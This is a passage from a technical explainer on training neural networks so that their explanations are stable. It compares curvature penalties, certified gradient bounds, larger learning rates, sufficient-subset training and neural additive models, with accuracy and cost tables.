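A network with low curvature has stable gradients, so developers can also aim for stability directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tested three ways of reducing curvature on CIFAR-10 in 2020:

- Weight decay shrinks the network's weights a little at every training step. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that smaller weights lower an upper limit on the curvature.
- The softplus function, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βt)), replaces the sharp corner of a ReLU with a smooth bend. Its second derivative is at most β/4, so a smaller β gives a gentler bend.
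- A curvature penalty adds the squared size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to the training loss. An exact calculation would need one backward pass through the network for every pixel, so they estimate the value with random vectors.

Each measure helped on its own, and combining all three worked best. The table gives the average correlation between explanations before and after adding noise, as in their comparison of explanation methods on an ordinary network.

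| Explanation method | Ordinary network | All three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Moderate settings reduced accuracy little or not at all. Weight decay even improved it, as the best network reached 88%, while every network trained without weight decay stayed below 86.5%. Strong weight decay or a large curvature penalty reduced accuracy. These tests used random noise, so they do not show how much a deliberate search could change the explanations.

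*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) proves bounds on how much a deliberate change to the input can alter a gradient explanation. The method uses interval arithmetic first to bound the neurons' values for every input within ε of the original, and then to bound the gradients computed backward through the network. This gives a range for each feature's gradient. During training, the method adds the total width of these ranges to the loss.

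When the score is the larger of p and q, both gradients can switch between 0 and 1 if the two features are nearly equal. Each range is then at least 1 wide, so together they add at least 2 to the loss. The penalty is zero only if the gradient is constant throughout the region, which means the network is linear there.

Wicker and colleagues used the ranges to certify that no small change could produce a particular misleading explanation. The attacker tried to put gender among the five most important features for loan and income data, and to move the importance to a corner for images. Only their training method gave useful certificates on all six datasets. It did not reduce accuracy on the financial data, but reduced it by about 3% on chest X-rays and 5% on images of skin conditions. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 2% for every increase of 0.01 in the distance used for training.

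In one of their strongest results, Wicker and colleagues proved that no image could move a fully connected digit network's explanation to a corner. But a nearly linear network would also pass this test, because its gradient would be nearly the same for every image. Its explanations would be very stable but would reveal little about why the network classified a particular digit as a 4. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the strongest penalty did produce a linear classifier.

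More linear networks may still be useful for detecting bias. Wicker and colleagues corrupted the labels in the financial data to favour one group, then measured how much of the gradient fell on the sensitive feature. The bias was much clearer in the gradients of networks trained with their penalty than in those of other networks.

### Cheaper methods since 2022

Curvature penalties require a lot of computation for large networks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, instead train with a larger learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. Large steps overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so training tends to end where the loss changes only gradually with the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that such networks also have lower curvature with respect to the input, under assumptions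 that include nearly converged training and a condition on how the learning rate affects the sizes of weights and signals. The theorem concerns an average over the randomness of training, so it does not guarantee that any particular explanation is stable.

In experiments on ImageNette, this approach gave competitive accuracy and more stable gradients with almost no extra computation. An explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long to train.

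The benefit often did not extend to attention maps, which many people use to explain transformers. A transformer's attention weights describe how much each part of the input draws on the others, and the softmax function makes them add up to 1. Larger learning rates allow attention to concentrate on very few parts, and a small change in the input can then shift it to other parts. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with a version that does not force the weights to add up to 1, attention maps became more stable too. They present this replacement as a test of the cause, not as a finished solution.

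*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains image transformers to rely on the same regions before and after a geometric change, such as a left-to-right flip. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the paper's stability score rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for a medium-sized transformer and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one, with a small loss of accuracy. A flip changes many pixel values at once, so these results measure a different kind of stability than the noise tests do.

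The table compares the costs. The experiments used different networks and different distances, so it shows rough magnitudes and not a ranking.

| Training | Data | Change in accuracy | Extra computation | Proof for a given input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subset training | CIFAR-10 | −1.96 points | 6.6 times the training time | none |
| Sufficient subset training | ImageNet | −4.7 points | 3.9 times the training time | none |
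| Adversarial training (Bhusal and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | −10.4 points | 40 attack steps per batch | none |
| Gradient bounds | medical images | −3% to −5% | about four forward passes per bound | limit on the change in gradients |
| Curvature penalty | ImageNette | best of the methods compared | about 4 times the training time | none |
| Larger learning rate | ImageNette | competitive | almost none | none |

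Sufficient subset training can save time overall if a network has to explain many predictions. Training on ImageNet took 80 hours instead of 21, but Anchor needs two minutes or more per photograph, so it would take up the extra 59 hours after about 1,800 explanations.

### Does a trained-in explanation describe the network?

A network trained with sufficient subset training outputs an explanation alongside its prediction, but it computes the prediction from the whole input, so nothing in the design forces the prediction to depend on the selected features. The size loss can even work against such dependence. For the three-input neuron, every set of features is sufficient within distance 0.1, including the empty set, so the network could select any feature, or none, and the predicted class would stay the same. The size loss is lowest when it selects none. A short explanation may therefore mean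 that the network is robust, not that the few selected pixels determine the prediction.

When Bassan and colleagues reduced the weight of the size loss almost to zero, the network kept selecting about half the pixels of each digit. They attribute this to the random starting values of the explanation output, which training hardly changed. They think this arbitrary half was probably enough to determine the digit. If so, high faithfulness does not show that the pixels were selected for a good reason. Testing random sets of the same size on the same network would be a simple control, but the published comparisons do not include one.

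Merlin-Arthur classifiers link explanation and prediction more closely, because Arthur makes the final prediction using only the features Merlin selects as the explanation. The explanation still doesn't show how Merlin selected those features, and Merlin is usually a neural network or an optimisation program with access to the whole input. Morgana limits how much information the selection itself can carry, but the strength of that limit depends on k.

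Training for stability changes the model itself, so the steadier gradient is still the model's correct gradient. This answers the objection that a faithful explanation of an unstable model should also be unstable. But the new explanation does not apply to the old model, which matters if an auditor wants to know why a network already in use refused a loan last year.

For some tasks, no training can give a network sufficient explanations. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that whether sufficient explanations exist depends on both the classifier and the kinds of pieces that can serve as explanations. Suppose a network has to distinguish a path through three nodes from a triangle. If an explanation can be any set of edges, the whole path is part of the triangle, so neither the path nor any part of it is sufficient. This is true of any network that classifies both graphs correctly, however it was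 trained. The solution here is to change the form of the explanation. If an explanation has to include every edge between the nodes it names, the path is no longer a piece of the triangle, and the whole path is a sufficient explanation.

Developers can also choose a network whose explanations are easy to prove. A neural additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results. As with the three-input neuron, the possible drops in the score then add up, so developers do not need to train an explanation output. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds a provably sufficient and minimal explanation. The number of parallel verifier queries it needs grows only logarithmically, whereas ordinary networks can need exponentially many. However, a neural additive model cannot represent interactions between features. For example, it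 could not compute the larger of p and q, because the effect of p on that score depends on the value of q.
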